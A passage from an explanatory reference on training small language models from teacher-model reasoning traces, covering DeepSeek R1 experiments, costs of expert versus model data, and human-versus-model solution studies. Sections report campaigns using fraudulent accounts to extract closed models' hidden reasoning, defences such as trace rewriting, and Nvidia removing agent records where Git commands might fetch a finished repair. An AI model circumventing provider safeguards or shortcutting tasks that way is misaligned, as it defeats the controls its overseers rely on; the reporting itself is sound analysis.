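Guo and colleagues also say that students trained on a strong teacher's output consistently do better than those trained directly on human-generated data. Their table can't support this claim, because none of the models in it learned reasoning from human-written solutions to the same problems. The section after next covers experiments that make that comparison.

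### Reinforcement learning against distillation

DeepSeek also tested whether a smaller model could reach these scores by reinforcement learning on its own attempts. It trained Qwen2.5-32B, the base model of the 32-billion-parameter student, on mathematics, code and science problems for more than 10,000 steps. The model generated 512 attempts per step, or over five million in total.

| Training of Qwen2.5-32B | AIME 2024 | AIME 2024, vote over 64 | MATH500 | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench |
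|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | 47.0 | 60.0 | 91.6 | 55.0 | 40.2 |
| Fine-tuning on the 800,000 examples | 72.6 | 83.3 | 94.3 | 62.1 | 57.2 |

Distillation outperformed reinforcement learning on every test, by 26 points on AIME. It is clearly the better choice for a developer who has a strong teacher and wants a good 32-billion-parameter model. The result is weaker evidence about the two methods in general, because the traces exist only because DeepSeek had already applied reinforcement learning to a model twenty times larger. The experiment therefore compares trial and error in a small model with copying the results of trial and error in a large one. Guo and colleagues recognise this and conclude that going "beyond the boundaries of human intelligence" may still require stronger base models and more reinforcement learning.

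The comparison also depends on how well the reinforcement learning run worked, and there was only one at this size. The resulting model did about as well as QwQ-32B-Preview, an early reasoning model from the Qwen team, so the run wasn't an obvious failure. The comparison doesn't include a distilled student trained further with reinforcement learning. DeepSeek expected substantial gains from this and left it to others.

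### What the small model gained from the traces

Hu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Why Distillation can Outperform Zero-RL*, looked for the reason behind DeepSeek's result. They had R1 write one reasoning trace for each of the 920 AIME problems from 1983 to 2023. They then fine-tuned the same Qwen base model for five passes on all the traces, including the roughly 15 percent with wrong answers. They compared this model with three open models that other groups had trained from the same base by reinforcement learning alone.

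| Model | Training problems | AIME 2024 | HMMT 2025 | MATH500 | Average tokens on AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B base | – | 16.8 | 1.9 | 70.1 | 1,148 |
| SimpleRL-32B | 8,000 | 27.3 | 5.4 | 89.2 | 1,182 |
| ORZ-32B | 57,000 | 41.9 | 20.9 | 90.7 | 10,174 |
| DAPO-32B | 17,000 | 50.6 | 13.8 | 68.0 | 7,916 |
| Fine-tuned on R1 traces | 920 | 61.2 | 34.6 | 93.8 | 13,975 |

The 920 traces thus produced most of the gain DeepSeek got from 800,000 examples, so the size of DeepSeek's dataset can't be the main reason distillation did better. DAPO-32B's low score on MATH500 is partly an artefact of its training problems, which all had whole-number answers. On one test problem, it found the fraction 3/56 but then gave an integer as its final answer.

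The models trained by reinforcement learning mostly worked through a fixed list of steps, as the base model did. The distilled model, like R1, kept stopping to question a step or try another approach. Hu and colleagues counted words and found that "wait", "maybe" and "alternatively" were frequent in the distilled model's solutions and almost absent from DAPO-32B's. Reinforcement learning changed how often the models used words that the base model already favoured, but had little effect on their use of words that were rare in the base model's output.

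The way GRPO works may explain this. It can only reward behaviour that appears in the model's own attempts. If the base model almost never abandons one approach to try another, very few attempts will both do this and reach the right answer. R1's traces contain many examples of switching approach, and fine-tuning trains the student to reproduce all of them.

Hu and colleagues tested whether the words themselves mattered by preventing the distilled model from producing sixteen expressions, including "wait", "maybe", "but" and "alternatively". Its AIME 2024 score fell from 61.2 to 50.3, about level with DAPO-32B, while its MATH500 score fell only from 93.8 to 91.7. By GPT-4o's count, changes of approach on AIME 2024 fell from 7.9 to 4.4 per solution. In one case the model switched to Chinese to write expressions of doubt that were blocked in English, so it had evidently learned more than a set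 of phrases.

This is good evidence that the exploratory style contributes to the score, but the size of the effect is uncertain. Banning "but" and "though" makes any text harder to write, and a similar ban on common words unrelated to reflection would show how much of the loss came from that difficulty. The list also included "me" and "okay". DeepSeek's annotators partly shaped R1's conversational voice, so some of these words may reflect their editing and have little to do with reasoning. "Wait" is a better indicator, because R1-Zero started using it without demonstrations. The distilled model also wrote the longest solutions, but length alone doesn't explain the ranking, since ORZ-32B wrote longer solutions than DAPO-32B on AIME and scored lower.

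R1-Zero is the main difficulty for this explanation, since it learned to reflect by reinforcement learning alone. Hu and colleagues suggest that a base model as large as DeepSeek-V3 may already reflect often enough for the algorithm to reinforce the behaviour, or that DeepSeek's prompts and settings were better, but they leave the matter open. DeepSeek's own early runs suggest that size matters, since models with 7 and 16 billion parameters became repetitive as their responses grew longer and didn't improve meaningfully on AIME.

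If a student model mainly needs several hundred examples of flexible problem solving, people might be able to write them. Hu and colleagues raise this possibility after giving GPT-4o two examples and a description of the behaviour and failing to get good traces from it. They hadn't yet tried having people write the examples.

### How other developers used the recipe

Nvidia adopted R1 as a teacher within months. *Llama-Nemotron* (Bercovich, Levy and colleagues, 2025) describes three models with 8, 49 and 253 billion parameters, which Nvidia derived from Meta's Llama 3 family. For mathematics, the team collected problems from the forums of Art of Problem Solving, a website for competition students. It took only the final answers from the discussions, not the solutions people had posted. R1 wrote 16 solutions to each problem, and another model removed those that didn't reach the expected answer.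 Where the forum gave no clear answer, the team used the most common answer among the generated solutions. For general requests, a reward model selected the responses.

The full dataset had 33 million examples, but only about 3.9 million contained long reasoning. The rest were mostly short answers to mathematics and coding problems, written by models that don't produce long reasoning. A line in each prompt marked whether the response included reasoning, so that users could later turn it on or off.

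| Model | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia's 253B model after fine-tuning | 74.6 | 60.4 | 66.4 | 60.6 |
| The same model after reinforcement learning | 80.8 | 72.5 | 76.0 | 66.3 |
| R1 | 79.8 | 70.0 | 71.5 | 65.9 |

Fine-tuning brought Nvidia's largest model close to R1's scores, and reinforcement learning then raised it above them. Bercovich and colleagues conclude that distillation "inherently sets an upper bound" on the student. The scores are consistent with that conclusion but don't prove it, because a student can fall short of its teacher for other reasons, such as the instability that appeared in this training after the first pass through the data. DeepSeek's pipeline provides a small counterexample, in which V3-Base scored 78.1 on AIME after training on the filtered output of a model that scored 74.0, though it scored half a point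 lower than that model on MATH500. Nvidia also found that the best fine-tuned model wasn't the best starting point for reinforcement learning, so it started from an earlier one with lower scores.

By 2026, developers no longer typically relied on a single teacher model. Nvidia's technical report *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) documents the fine-tuning data for a model with 550 billion parameters. Much of that data is for agents, which use tools over many steps to work through a task.

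| Task | Source of the tasks | Teacher |
|---|---|---|
| Web search | Chains of facts from the Wikidata database | MiniMax 2.1 |
| Searches needing 50 to 100 queries | Selected with commercial data vendors | MiniMax 2.5, GLM 5.1 |
| Work in a command-line terminal | Existing mathematics and coding data, and tasks written by DeepSeek-V3.2 | DeepSeek-V3.2 |
| Repairing software | Public collections of real GitHub issues | MiniMax-M2.5, Qwen3-Coder |

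All of these teachers are open models from Chinese companies. OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B also supplied shorter reasoning traces for a medium-effort mode. People still wrote the original bug reports, and the vendors helped find the hardest search tasks, but models produced the worked examples.

The filters have changed along with the tasks. An agent can repair a program and still show habits that a student model shouldn't copy, so Nvidia removed software-repair records in which the agent kept alternating between edits and tests without progress, or read through the code at length and hardly changed anything. It also removed any record in which the agent used certain commands of the version-control program Git, such as those that download code from elsewhere, presumably because they could give the agent access to a finished repair.

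Fine-tuning on such records is now often only the first step. Nvidia followed it with reinforcement learning and then on-policy distillation from several specialised teachers, and *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) describes the same sequence for the larger of two newer models. DeepSeek has moved in this direction too, and for *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) it trained separate expert models in fields such as mathematics and coding, each by fine-tuning and then reinforcement learning. A single student model then learned from all of them while writing its own solutions.

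## What human experts and teacher models cost

The open developers described so far took nearly all their worked solutions from models. Over the same period, the largest laboratories raised their spending on human experts to billions of dollars a year. Price explains much of this. A teacher model can write a solution for a few cents, while an hour of an expert's time costs $25 to $150, so laboratories increasingly pay experts for work that a teacher model can't do.

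### The market in expert work

Laboratories buy much of this work from vendors that recruit the experts and manage their output. Surge AI, which organised most of the work on GSM8K in 2021, is one of the largest. According to The Verge's *Feeding the machine* (2025), Mercor started in 2023 as a recruiting service and moved into training data after another vendor, Scale AI, asked it for 1,200 software engineers. Handshake ran a careers network for students for a decade before entering the market in 2025.

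Surge's contractors earned about $30 an hour in 2025. By August 2026, its recruiting platform advertised $25 to $50 an hour for general work and $75 to $150 for specialists in engineering, law, medicine and finance, according to Contrary Research, which writes for investors. Competitors that hire in poorer countries pay about $5 an hour. Laboratories pay more than this because the vendor adds a margin, but Surge doesn't publish its prices.

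| Vendor | Revenue in 2024 | Annualised revenue, late 2025 | Annualised revenue, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surge AI | over $1 billion | – | – |
| Scale AI | $870 million | – | – |
| Mercor | – | $500 million | $2 billion |
| Handshake AI | – | $150 million | $1 billion |

Annualised revenue projects recent sales over a full year, so for a fast-growing company it exceeds revenue from the past twelve months. The 2026 figures come from Contrary Research and are gross, so they presumably include the money vendors pass on to the experts.

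There are no good statistics on what the laboratories spend in total. Investors and people in the industry gave The Verge rough estimates of more than $10 billion for 2025, most of it from about five companies. Estimates for 2026 are too far apart to be very useful. One is $2.6 billion for the whole data-labelling market, which is less than the annualised revenue of Mercor and Handshake together. Contrary Research estimates $35 billion to $70 billion. It took the $700 billion that five large technology companies are investing in equipment, counted half of that as computing for AI, and assumed that spending on data equals 10 to 20 percent of spending on computing. The last assumption comes from the chief executive of Turing, a company that sells data. The vendors' growth suggests that laboratories spent more in 2026 than in 2025, but not how much more.

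### What the experts now produce

None of these estimates separates writing solutions from other expert work, but vendors' accounts of demand suggest that solutions are a shrinking share of that work. Much of the new demand is for grading rubrics (lists of criteria for judging an answer) and environments (simplified copies of software in which an agent can practise a task). Surge marketed environments as its biggest product in August 2026, and Contrary Research reports that Anthropic's leaders had discussed spending more than $1 billion on them in one year.

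Rubrics can be detailed. In a medical benchmark that OpenAI released, an answer to a question about an unresponsive neighbour earns credit for advising the user to check for a pulse, find a defibrillator and perform CPR, and the rubric has 16 further criteria. People who write rubrics told The Verge that one can easily take ten hours or more to refine, and people in the industry said that laboratories order tens to hundreds of thousands for a single training run. At ten hours each and $50 an hour, 10,000 rubrics would cost $5 million and 100,000 would cost $50 million.

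A rubric costs more than most worked solutions, but it can be better value because it can score any number of the student's own attempts, while a solution gives the student only one example to copy. A $500 rubric used to score a thousand attempts adds 50 cents to the cost of each. Rubrics also allow reinforcement learning on tasks such as legal or consulting work, where no program can check the answer. They were less necessary for mathematics and code, where attempts could already be scored using known answers and tests.

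Laboratories still buy the older kinds of data. Surge's founder, Edwin Chen, says that the old and new kinds complement each other and that demand for all of them keeps growing. He has an interest in saying so, but the overall growth in spending makes it plausible. Expert-written solutions can therefore make up a smaller share of the market than in 2022 and still bring in as much money.

### Cost per accepted example

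For a human-written demonstration, the cost is

cost per accepted example = (hours × hourly rate) / acceptance rate + review

and for a teacher's trace it is

cost per accepted example = (tokens × price per token) / acceptance rate + checking

Dividing the production cost by the acceptance rate accounts for rejected attempts. If each attempt passes with probability a, the developer needs an average of 1/a attempts for each example it keeps, so a 50 percent acceptance rate doubles the production cost per kept example. Review and checking costs include the cost of judging every attempt, even rejected ones, divided by the number of examples kept.

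A single acceptance rate is enough to estimate the cost when a developer draws the same number of responses to every problem and keeps all the correct ones. A developer who wants one correct solution to each problem pays more than that estimate. Suppose the teacher succeeds in 90 percent of attempts on half the problems and in 10 percent on the other half. The easy problems need 1.1 attempts on average and the hard ones need 10, so the overall average is about 5.6 attempts per problem, and most of the spending is on hard problems. Using the average success rate of 50 percent would give an estimate of only two attempts. The formula also assumes that discarding wrong answers is worth the cost, which a later section examines.

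### A set of 800,000 examples

The table below applies both formulas to a training set the size of DeepSeek's. The hourly rates fall within the range that Surge's platform advertised, and the token count is the average length of DeepSeek's examples. The working times, acceptance rates, checking costs and token prices are assumptions, chosen to produce a range of totals from cheap to expensive. Every row excludes the cost of the problems and their reference answers, which a developer needs with either source. The human rows also exclude the vendor's margin.

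| Source | One attempt | Acceptance rate | Review or checking | Cost per accepted example | 800,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generalist, short solution | 30 minutes at $30 an hour | 80% | $5 | $23.75 | $19 million |
| Skilled writer, full solution | 1 hour at $50 an hour | 80% | $12.50 | $75 | $60 million |
| Specialist, long reasoning | 3 hours at $100 an hour | 80% | $50 | $425 | $340 million |
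| Cheap teacher | 5,355 tokens at $2 per million | 50% | $0.01 | $0.03 | $25,000 |
| Mid-priced teacher | 5,355 tokens at $10 per million | 50% | $0.01 | $0.12 | $94,000 |
| Expensive teacher, hard problems | 5,355 tokens at $50 per million | 25% | $0.05 | $1.12 | $900,000 |

The middle human estimate is about 640 times the middle teacher estimate. Even the cheapest human set costs 21 times as much as the most expensive teacher set, so only very large errors in the assumptions could make the human set cheaper. Time is also an obstacle, because the $60 million set takes a million hours to write and another 200,000 to review, about a year's work for 600 people.

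The specialist row describes the closest human equivalent of a reasoning trace. 5,355 tokens are about 4,000 words, by the common rule of thumb of three quarters of a word per token. Typing that many words at 30 words a minute would take 2.2 hours, not counting the time needed to solve the problem.

The teacher's cost advantage depends heavily on automatic checking. Suppose no program can judge the answers, and a skilled reader paid $50 an hour must spend 15 minutes on each attempt. If half the attempts are rejected, checking costs $25 for each accepted example, and the mid-priced teacher's set rises from $94,000 to about $20 million. The human-written set then costs only three times as much. This applies to much of law, medicine and business, where experts can disagree about whether an answer is right, which is another reason laboratories buy rubrics for these fields.

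The size of the training set also matters. A set of 1,000 examples, like the one used to train s1, would cost $425,000 at the specialist's price and about $120 with the mid-priced teacher model. A large laboratory could afford either, and for a set this small, the human price could easily be justified if it produced a better student model.

### The cost of making the teacher

DeepSeek's own figure is lower than any estimate in the table. *DeepSeek-R1* lists about 5,000 GPU hours in its cost table for creating R1's fine-tuning data. A GPU hour is one hour's use of one graphics processor, in this case an Nvidia H800. At an assumed rental price of $2 an hour, the data cost $10,000, or 1.2 cents per example. This is the marginal cost of producing examples when the teacher already exists.

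DeepSeek first had to train the teacher, R1. It estimated that training the base model, V3, took about 2.8 million H800 hours, or $5.6 million at a rental price of $2 an hour. It then trained R1-Zero on 512 H800s for about 198 hours, and R1 on the same number for about 80 hours.

| Costs included | H800 hours | Total at $2 an hour | Per example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Creating the fine-tuning data | 5,000 | $10,000 | $0.012 |
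| Also training R1-Zero and R1 | 147,000 | $294,000 | $0.37 |
| Also training DeepSeek-V3 | 2.9 million | $5.9 million | $7.30 |

Including the reinforcement learning multiplies the cost of each example by about 30, and including V3 multiplies it by almost 600. The middle row somewhat overstates what this dataset required, because the 80 hours probably include training done after the teacher wrote the examples. All the rows omit salaries, the pay of the annotators who edited the early traces, and DeepSeek's preliminary experiments on a smaller model.

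Even the $5.9 million total is well below the $19 million for the cheapest human-written set. The comparison changes with the number of examples. If F is the cost of making the teacher, m the marginal cost of an example and h the price of a human-written one, then making a teacher is cheaper once the number of examples exceeds

N = F / (h − m)

With F at $5.9 million, the threshold is about 250,000 examples at the generalist's price, 79,000 at the skilled writer's and 14,000 at the specialist's. These estimates are high because they assign the full cost of V3 to a single dataset, although DeepSeek also built its ordinary chat model on V3. The human prices include the cost of a mathematician's education only to the extent that it raises her hourly rate.

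Most developers who distil do not pay the full cost of developing the models they rely on. The s1 team, for example, did not pay to develop its teacher, Gemini, or the Qwen model it trained. A laboratory whose own model is the strongest has no better teacher to copy, so it has to pay for reinforcement learning, experts or both. This may partly explain why a few leading laboratories account for most of the spending on expert work.

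### What the pre-training text would cost

The full cost of a teacher model also includes the cost of its training text, which developers have mostly not paid for. In *The Most Expensive Part of an LLM should be its Training Data*, Kandpal and Raffel (2025) estimated what it would cost to pay people to write that text from scratch. For each of 64 language models released between 2016 and 2024, they compared this estimate with the cost of training the model, which covered hardware, energy and, for some models, staff.

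They kept their method deliberately simple, ignoring the quality of the text, counting the words and assuming that a person writes 30 words a minute without stopping to think. They set the wage at $3.85 an hour, the median of the minimum wages in 167 countries, which gives about a fifth of a cent per word. At that rate, a 70,000-word novel would cost $150 and the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* $85,560. The encyclopaedia's fifteenth edition actually cost $32 million before printing, almost 400 times as much.

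Even at these prices, the text would cost at least ten times as much as the training for every model in the study, including about 300 times as much for GPT-4 and 6,000 times as much for DeepSeek-V3. Kandpal and Raffel also compared the cost of the text with the annual revenue of ten companies that train large models. It was more than a tenth of a year's revenue for eight of them, and more than a full year's revenue for three.

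The ratios depend as much on the price of training as on the text. V3's is high partly because DeepSeek trained the model cheaply, and it would rise further if computing became cheaper, even if the text stayed the same. The cost of replacing a text also differs from what a developer would have to pay to use it. Most web pages were already written for other reasons, and many of their writers might accept far less than the cost of writing the page again. But a wage of $3.85 an hour is far too low for textbooks and research papers. Kandpal and Raffel use the estimate to argue for paying writers and don't claim that it is a market price.

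Their method also gives a lower limit on what it would cost to have people write DeepSeek's fine-tuning set. Its 4.3 billion tokens are about 3.2 billion words, and paying people $3.85 an hour to type them continuously would cost $6.9 million. That is 690 times what DeepSeek spent on creating the set, and more than the cost of training V3, R1-Zero and R1 combined. The teacher model's advantage therefore comes mainly from how fast it writes, and doesn't depend on experts being highly paid.

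### Closed teachers and hidden reasoning

DeepSeek published R1, so other developers can run it on their own hardware and read its full traces. The strongest teachers, however, are closed models that customers can use only through the owner's service. Besides paying per token, these customers face restrictions on what they may do with the output and can't see the model's reasoning.

OpenAI revised its usage policies on 20 November 2026. They forbid customers to use its models or their output to create training data or tasks, grade or rank responses, or select data for a model meant to replace OpenAI's own. The ban also covers work done on someone else's behalf. Distillation is still possible with permission. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, notes that OpenAI, like some other companies, offers business customers tools for distilling its models.

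OpenAI shows users only a summary of a model's reasoning. *Combatting adversarial distillation*, which OpenAI published on the same day as the new policies, compares the effects of training a student model on such summaries and on the exact reasoning traces. A teacher of about the same class as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra model carried out programming and defensive cybersecurity tasks. OpenAI then trained one copy of the student on the summaries and another on the traces, and gave both a short round of reinforcement learning. The scores below, in percent, are from *OpenAI、AIの「推論」抜き取り対策を公表* (2026), an article on the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞. ExploitBench measures how far a model can exploit known weaknesses in software such as browsers, and SEC-bench Pro is another security test.

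| Test and conditions | Trained on summaries | Trained on exact traces |
|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench, before reinforcement learning | 13.9 | 20.3 |
| SEC-bench Pro, before reinforcement learning | 1.5 | 13.3 |
| ExploitBench, after reinforcement learning | 26.2 | 36.0 |
| SEC-bench Pro, after reinforcement learning | 30.6 | 38.4 |
| ExploitBench, after reinforcement learning, small budget | 18.0 | 13.6 |

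In the first four rows, each student could use up to about 520,000 weighted tokens, and the student trained on exact traces did better in all four. Reinforcement learning narrowed its lead on SEC-bench Pro from 12 points to 8 but widened it on ExploitBench from 6 to 10. With only about 16,000 tokens, the student trained on exact traces fell behind. It had probably learned to reason at length, as students trained on R1's traces do, and ran out of tokens.

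OpenAI concludes that protecting exact traces limits the transfer of ability. This fits earlier evidence that students learn from the exploratory parts of a trace, which a summary would mostly omit. But the result comes from one student model, and OpenAI has a commercial reason to hide its traces. Exact traces are also longer than summaries, so the student that saw them trained on more text. An experiment could separate the effect of detail from the effect of quantity by adding summaries of other tasks until both students trained on the same number of tokens.

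A provider can also rewrite the traces it does show. *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (2026) presents a method that lowered students' accuracy by up to 61.3 percent, while the teacher's performance held steady or improved. The method harmed stronger students more, perhaps because they learned the corrupted patterns more thoroughly. If providers adopted such methods, a developer could pay full price for traces that look sound and end up with a worse student.

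Protecting a model against imitation raises costs for customers who are not trying to train a rival. In OpenAI's newer models, an application that edits the earlier part of a conversation can lose the reasoning that followed, and the customer then pays for the model to redo it. Anthropic announced its own safeguards in October 2026 and said they mistakenly block under 0.1 percent of legitimate requests. It still charges for blocked requests, 日本時事新聞 reports.

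### Disputes over unauthorised distillation

On 23 February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of using its Claude models without permission to improve their own. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) reports that the three companies had more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, in breach of Anthropic's terms of service and its ban on commercial use in China.

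| Company | Exchanges with Claude | Main targets, according to Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading against rubrics, rewording politically sensitive answers |
| Moonshot AI | over 3.4 million | Agents and tool use, coding, data analysis, computer vision |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | Coding by agents, tool use |

Anthropic says it traced the accounts with high confidence, using technical records and in some cases information from other companies. Its post includes no response from the three accused. OpenAI made a similar accusation on 30 September 2026 in *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*. It described an attempt to obtain its models' hidden reasoning that began in July, and judged that people connected with Moonshot were central to it.

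According to Anthropic, these companies lacked permission, and price was probably not their main obstacle. If every exchange had been as long as DeepSeek's average training example and cost $10 per million tokens, all 16 million would have cost about $860,000. Exchanges with agents can be much longer, so the actual total may have been several times higher, but it would still be small compared with the cost of equivalent human work. The rubric-based grading also suggests that a teacher model can take over some of the judging that laboratories pay experts to do.

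Anthropic also claims that these laboratories' rapid progress depends "in significant part" on abilities taken from American models. Establishing that would require comparing the same model trained with and without Claude's output, not just counting exchanges. DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges are few compared with the 800,000 examples it made for R1, mostly with its own models.

The accusations revived what Lichtenberg (2026), in *Fortune*, calls a yearslong debate over the line between fraud and standard practice. Nathan Lambert, who builds open models at the research institute Ai2, argues in Interconnects' *The distillation panic* (2026) that the alarm is overstated. He writes that distillation is a standard technique and that Ai2's own Olmo models were trained on output from a mix of open and closed teacher models. Companies have long banned others from using their output to train competing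 models but have rarely enforced the ban. Questioned in court by a lawyer for OpenAI, Elon Musk first said that AI companies generally distill one another's technology, then said that his company xAI had "partly" distilled OpenAI's.

Lambert agrees that providers should be able to keep their models' reasoning private, and he would call it abuse if the three companies used false identities and bypassed safeguards, as alleged. He objects to the phrase "distillation attack" because he thinks it will make the technique itself seem suspect. He fears that lawmakers might then restrict open Chinese models, which many academics and small companies in the West depend on. Anthropic's post also describes distillation as widely used and legitimate, so the two sides differ mainly over how much the unauthorised use matters and how governments should respond.

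Lambert adds the investor Kevin Xu's argument that if Chinese laboratories rely on American models to stay close to the frontier, they may never learn the techniques they would need to take the lead, and that cutting them off could make them stronger in the long run. This assumes that distillation replaces a laboratory's own research. DeepSeek's work on R1-Zero is evidence that at least one of the accused companies was also doing such research.

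## Human and model solutions to the same problems

Two experiments published in 2025 directly compared human and model solutions, a comparison missing from DeepSeek's results. In both, researchers fine-tuned the same student model on human-written and on model-written solutions to largely the same problems, and the model-written solutions usually produced better results. Neither experiment used the best human data a laboratory could commission, and other recent work gets more out of expert writing by changing how the student learns from it.

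### Fifty problems, two sets of solutions

In *The Challenge of Teaching Reasoning to LLMs Without RL or Distillation*, Du, Kisačanin and colleagues at Nvidia (2025) randomly selected 50 problems from the Art of Problem Solving forums. Most were between the AIME and the harder USA Mathematical Olympiad in difficulty. One asks for all whole-number solutions of x² + 2y² = z². The team collected one set of solutions from the reasoning model QwQ-32B-Preview and another from volunteers, former math competitors who were now students, professors and engineers.

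QwQ wrote 512 solutions to each problem, and the team kept one that reached the right final answer in roughly 3,000 tokens, to match the length of the human text. The student was the base model Qwen2.5-32B. The test was 256 problems from the 2024 and 2025 AIME and HMMT, a tournament run by Harvard and MIT students, with 64 attempts at each problem. For comparison, the team used Qwen2.5-Math-72B-Instruct, a larger model that specialises in mathematics but doesn't reason at length.

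| Training data for Qwen2.5-32B | Examples | Average tokens | Pass@1 | Maj@64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ traces | 50 | 3,444 | 19.3 | 33.6 |
| QwQ traces | 20 | about 3,600 | 17.1 | 27.7 |
| Human text, version 1 | 50 | 2,679 | 5.5 | 15.2 |
| Human text, version 2 | 50 | 2,840 | 5.0 | 13.3 |
| Human text, version 3 | 50 | 3,088 | 3.9 | 10.9 |
| Human text, version 4 | 50 | 3,171 | 4.5 | 13.3 |
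| Version 4, edited by a model | 50 | 2,591 | 7.8 | 18.0 |
| Version 4, edited by a model that saw QwQ traces | 50 | 1,367 | 10.0 | 15.6 |
| Ordinary solutions from a Qwen chat model | 4,953 | 1,214 | 11.5 | 14.5 |
| None, with 20 QwQ traces in the prompt | – | – | 5.4 | 13.3 |
| *Qwen2.5-Math-72B-Instruct, for comparison* | – | – | 11.7 | 16.1 |

The student fine-tuned on 50 QwQ traces scored three and a half times as high on a single attempt as the one fine-tuned on the best version of the human text, and its majority vote was right on 86 problems instead of 39. Fine-tuning on human text gave about the same score as putting 20 QwQ traces in the prompt without fine-tuning. Majority voting nearly tripled the score of the student trained on version 1, so this student could often find the right answer but rarely did so reliably.

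After training on just twenty traces, the student beat the 72-billion-parameter model by five points on single attempts and eleven on the vote. The traces contain about 70,000 tokens, less than a long novel, and can't have taught the student much mathematics. This is the strongest evidence so far that traces activate abilities from pre-training, but the result holds only for the largest student. When Du and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-14B on the same traces, the 7B model scored below the 72-billion-parameter model and the 14B model barely beat it. The smaller students may still have improved, since beating a 72-billion-parameter specialist is a hard test for a model a tenth of its size. DeepSeek's distilled models show that students with 7 and 14 billion parameters can learn to reason from hundreds of thousands of traces.

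### From finished proof to order of discovery

The team revised the human solutions three times, trying to give them the qualities that made the traces effective. For version 1, it asked the volunteers to document their thinking in great detail and told them not to copy the style of models such as DeepSeek-R1. Their solutions explained more than a textbook usually does.

Version 2 divided each solution into phases with fixed headings. The writer restated the problem, tried a straightforward approach, marked a mistake or obstacle with "But wait...", tried something else and gave the final answer. Version 3 added a technique the team knew from teaching, "going back to the first grade", in which the solver first works through special cases or a much simpler problem.

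In version 4, the team rearranged the solutions so that each step followed from earlier ones. A model's trace presents steps in the order the model finds them. It may establish that angles A and B of a triangle are equal, then that B and C are equal, and then conclude that the triangle is equilateral. People usually write a solution after they have solved the problem, and they tend to put the conclusion before the steps that support it. A human reader can follow either order, but a model that has learned to write the conclusion first has to guess it, because it hasn't yet written the steps needed to derive it.

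Rearranging the steps didn't help much. Version 4 scored slightly higher than version 3 but lower than version 1. Its writers already knew the answers and put the steps in an order in which someone might have discovered them, so it probably lacked a solver's real dead ends and the reasons for trying them. The result is evidence against rearranging finished solutions, but we can learn little from it about records that experts make while still looking for the answer.

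### Mixed styles, few examples and one training setup

Du and colleagues suggest that part of the problem was variety of style. Several people wrote the human solutions, whereas one model wrote all the traces. With only 50 examples, a student model may be unable to learn which features of the text matter.

The editing experiment gives this some support. The team asked Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an ordinary chat model, to add self-questioning and checks to version 4 and leave the rest unchanged. Instead, the model cut repetition and made the solutions more uniform, and the student's single-attempt score rose from 4.5 to 7.8 percent. The score reached 10.0 percent when the editing model also saw QwQ traces as examples.

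That second edit cut the text by more than half, to about the length of the chat model's own solutions, and the score was close to the one those solutions produce. The editor may have replaced much of the human writing with its own. Version 2 is also evidence against the style explanation, because its common headings should have made the solutions more alike, yet the score fell slightly. A cleaner test would be to have one person write all 50 solutions, or to mix traces from several reasoning models and see whether the student gets worse.

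The comparison among the four human versions is weak evidence. Their majority votes were right on 39, 34, 28 and 34 problems, each after a single training run, and differences of this size could easily come from chance. The gap between 39 and 86 is far too large to come from chance.

A more serious doubt is that the team tuned its training settings on the 50 QwQ traces and then used the best ones for everything. The learning rate (the size of each change to the parameters) mattered a great deal. With a rate ten times higher, the same traces brought the student to only 6.5 percent, and with one ten times lower, to 8.5 percent. These scores aren't far above those for human text. If human text needs a different learning rate, the experiment underestimates how well a student can learn from it. The student also went through all 50 examples fifty times, which could do more harm with unfamiliar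 text, because such text starts with a higher loss and causes larger corrections. A separate search for good settings on the human solutions would have taken little compute and made the result much stronger.

Length and vocabulary are less likely explanations. Training on QwQ traces that averaged 2,421 tokens, shorter than any of the unedited human versions, still raised the student's score to 19.7 percent. Removing the ten most common reflective phrases, such as "but wait", from the traces lowered the score only from 19.3 to 18.7 percent. Hu and colleagues saw a larger loss on the AIME when they stopped a distilled model from producing such words, but they intervened while the model was solving problems. A student trained on traces without the phrases can still learn when to change course and use other words to do so.

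### Answer keys against a larger model

*Shape of Thought*, the source of the starting-loss figures at the beginning of this reference, compares human and model solutions on a larger scale but with simpler material. Chandra and colleagues used ordinary step-by-step solutions like those in MATH and GSM8K rather than long exploratory traces. The teacher, Google's chat model Gemma-2-27B-IT, wrote 64 solutions to each training problem. Where a problem had both correct and incorrect final answers, the team drew one solution of each kind.

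The students were Gemma-2-2B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-1.5B. Besides the two mathematics datasets, the team used MBPP, a collection of about a thousand short Python tasks, and Countdown, a number puzzle for which no human solutions exist. The table shows each student's best score during training, in percent. The "untrained" column shows the better of the student's scores with zero and with four examples in the prompt.

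| Task | Student | Untrained | Human solutions | Teacher, wrong answers | Teacher, right answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | Gemma 2B | 17 | 17 | 19 | 23 |
| MATH500 | Llama 8B | 19 | 19 | 23 | 22 |
| MATH500 | Qwen 1.5B | 53 | 56 | 53 | 52 |
| GSM8K | Gemma 2B | 25 | 29 | 40 | 38 |
| GSM8K | Llama 8B | 39 | 39 | 59 | 58 |
| GSM8K | Qwen 1.5B | 69 | 70 | 69 | 70 |
| MBPP | Gemma 2B | – | 22 | 26 | 29 |
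| MBPP | Llama 8B | – | 40 | 43 | 49 |
| MBPP | Qwen 1.5B | – | 28 | 45 | 47 |
| Countdown | Gemma 2B | 6 | – | 16 | 36 |
| Countdown | Llama 8B | 16 | – | 21 | 38 |
| Countdown | Qwen 1.5B | 9 | – | 18 | 34 |

Gemma and Llama did better after training on the teacher's solutions than on human-written ones in every task that allows the comparison, even when all of the teacher's answers were wrong. Training on thousands of human-written MATH solutions helped these two models no more than including four worked examples in a prompt.

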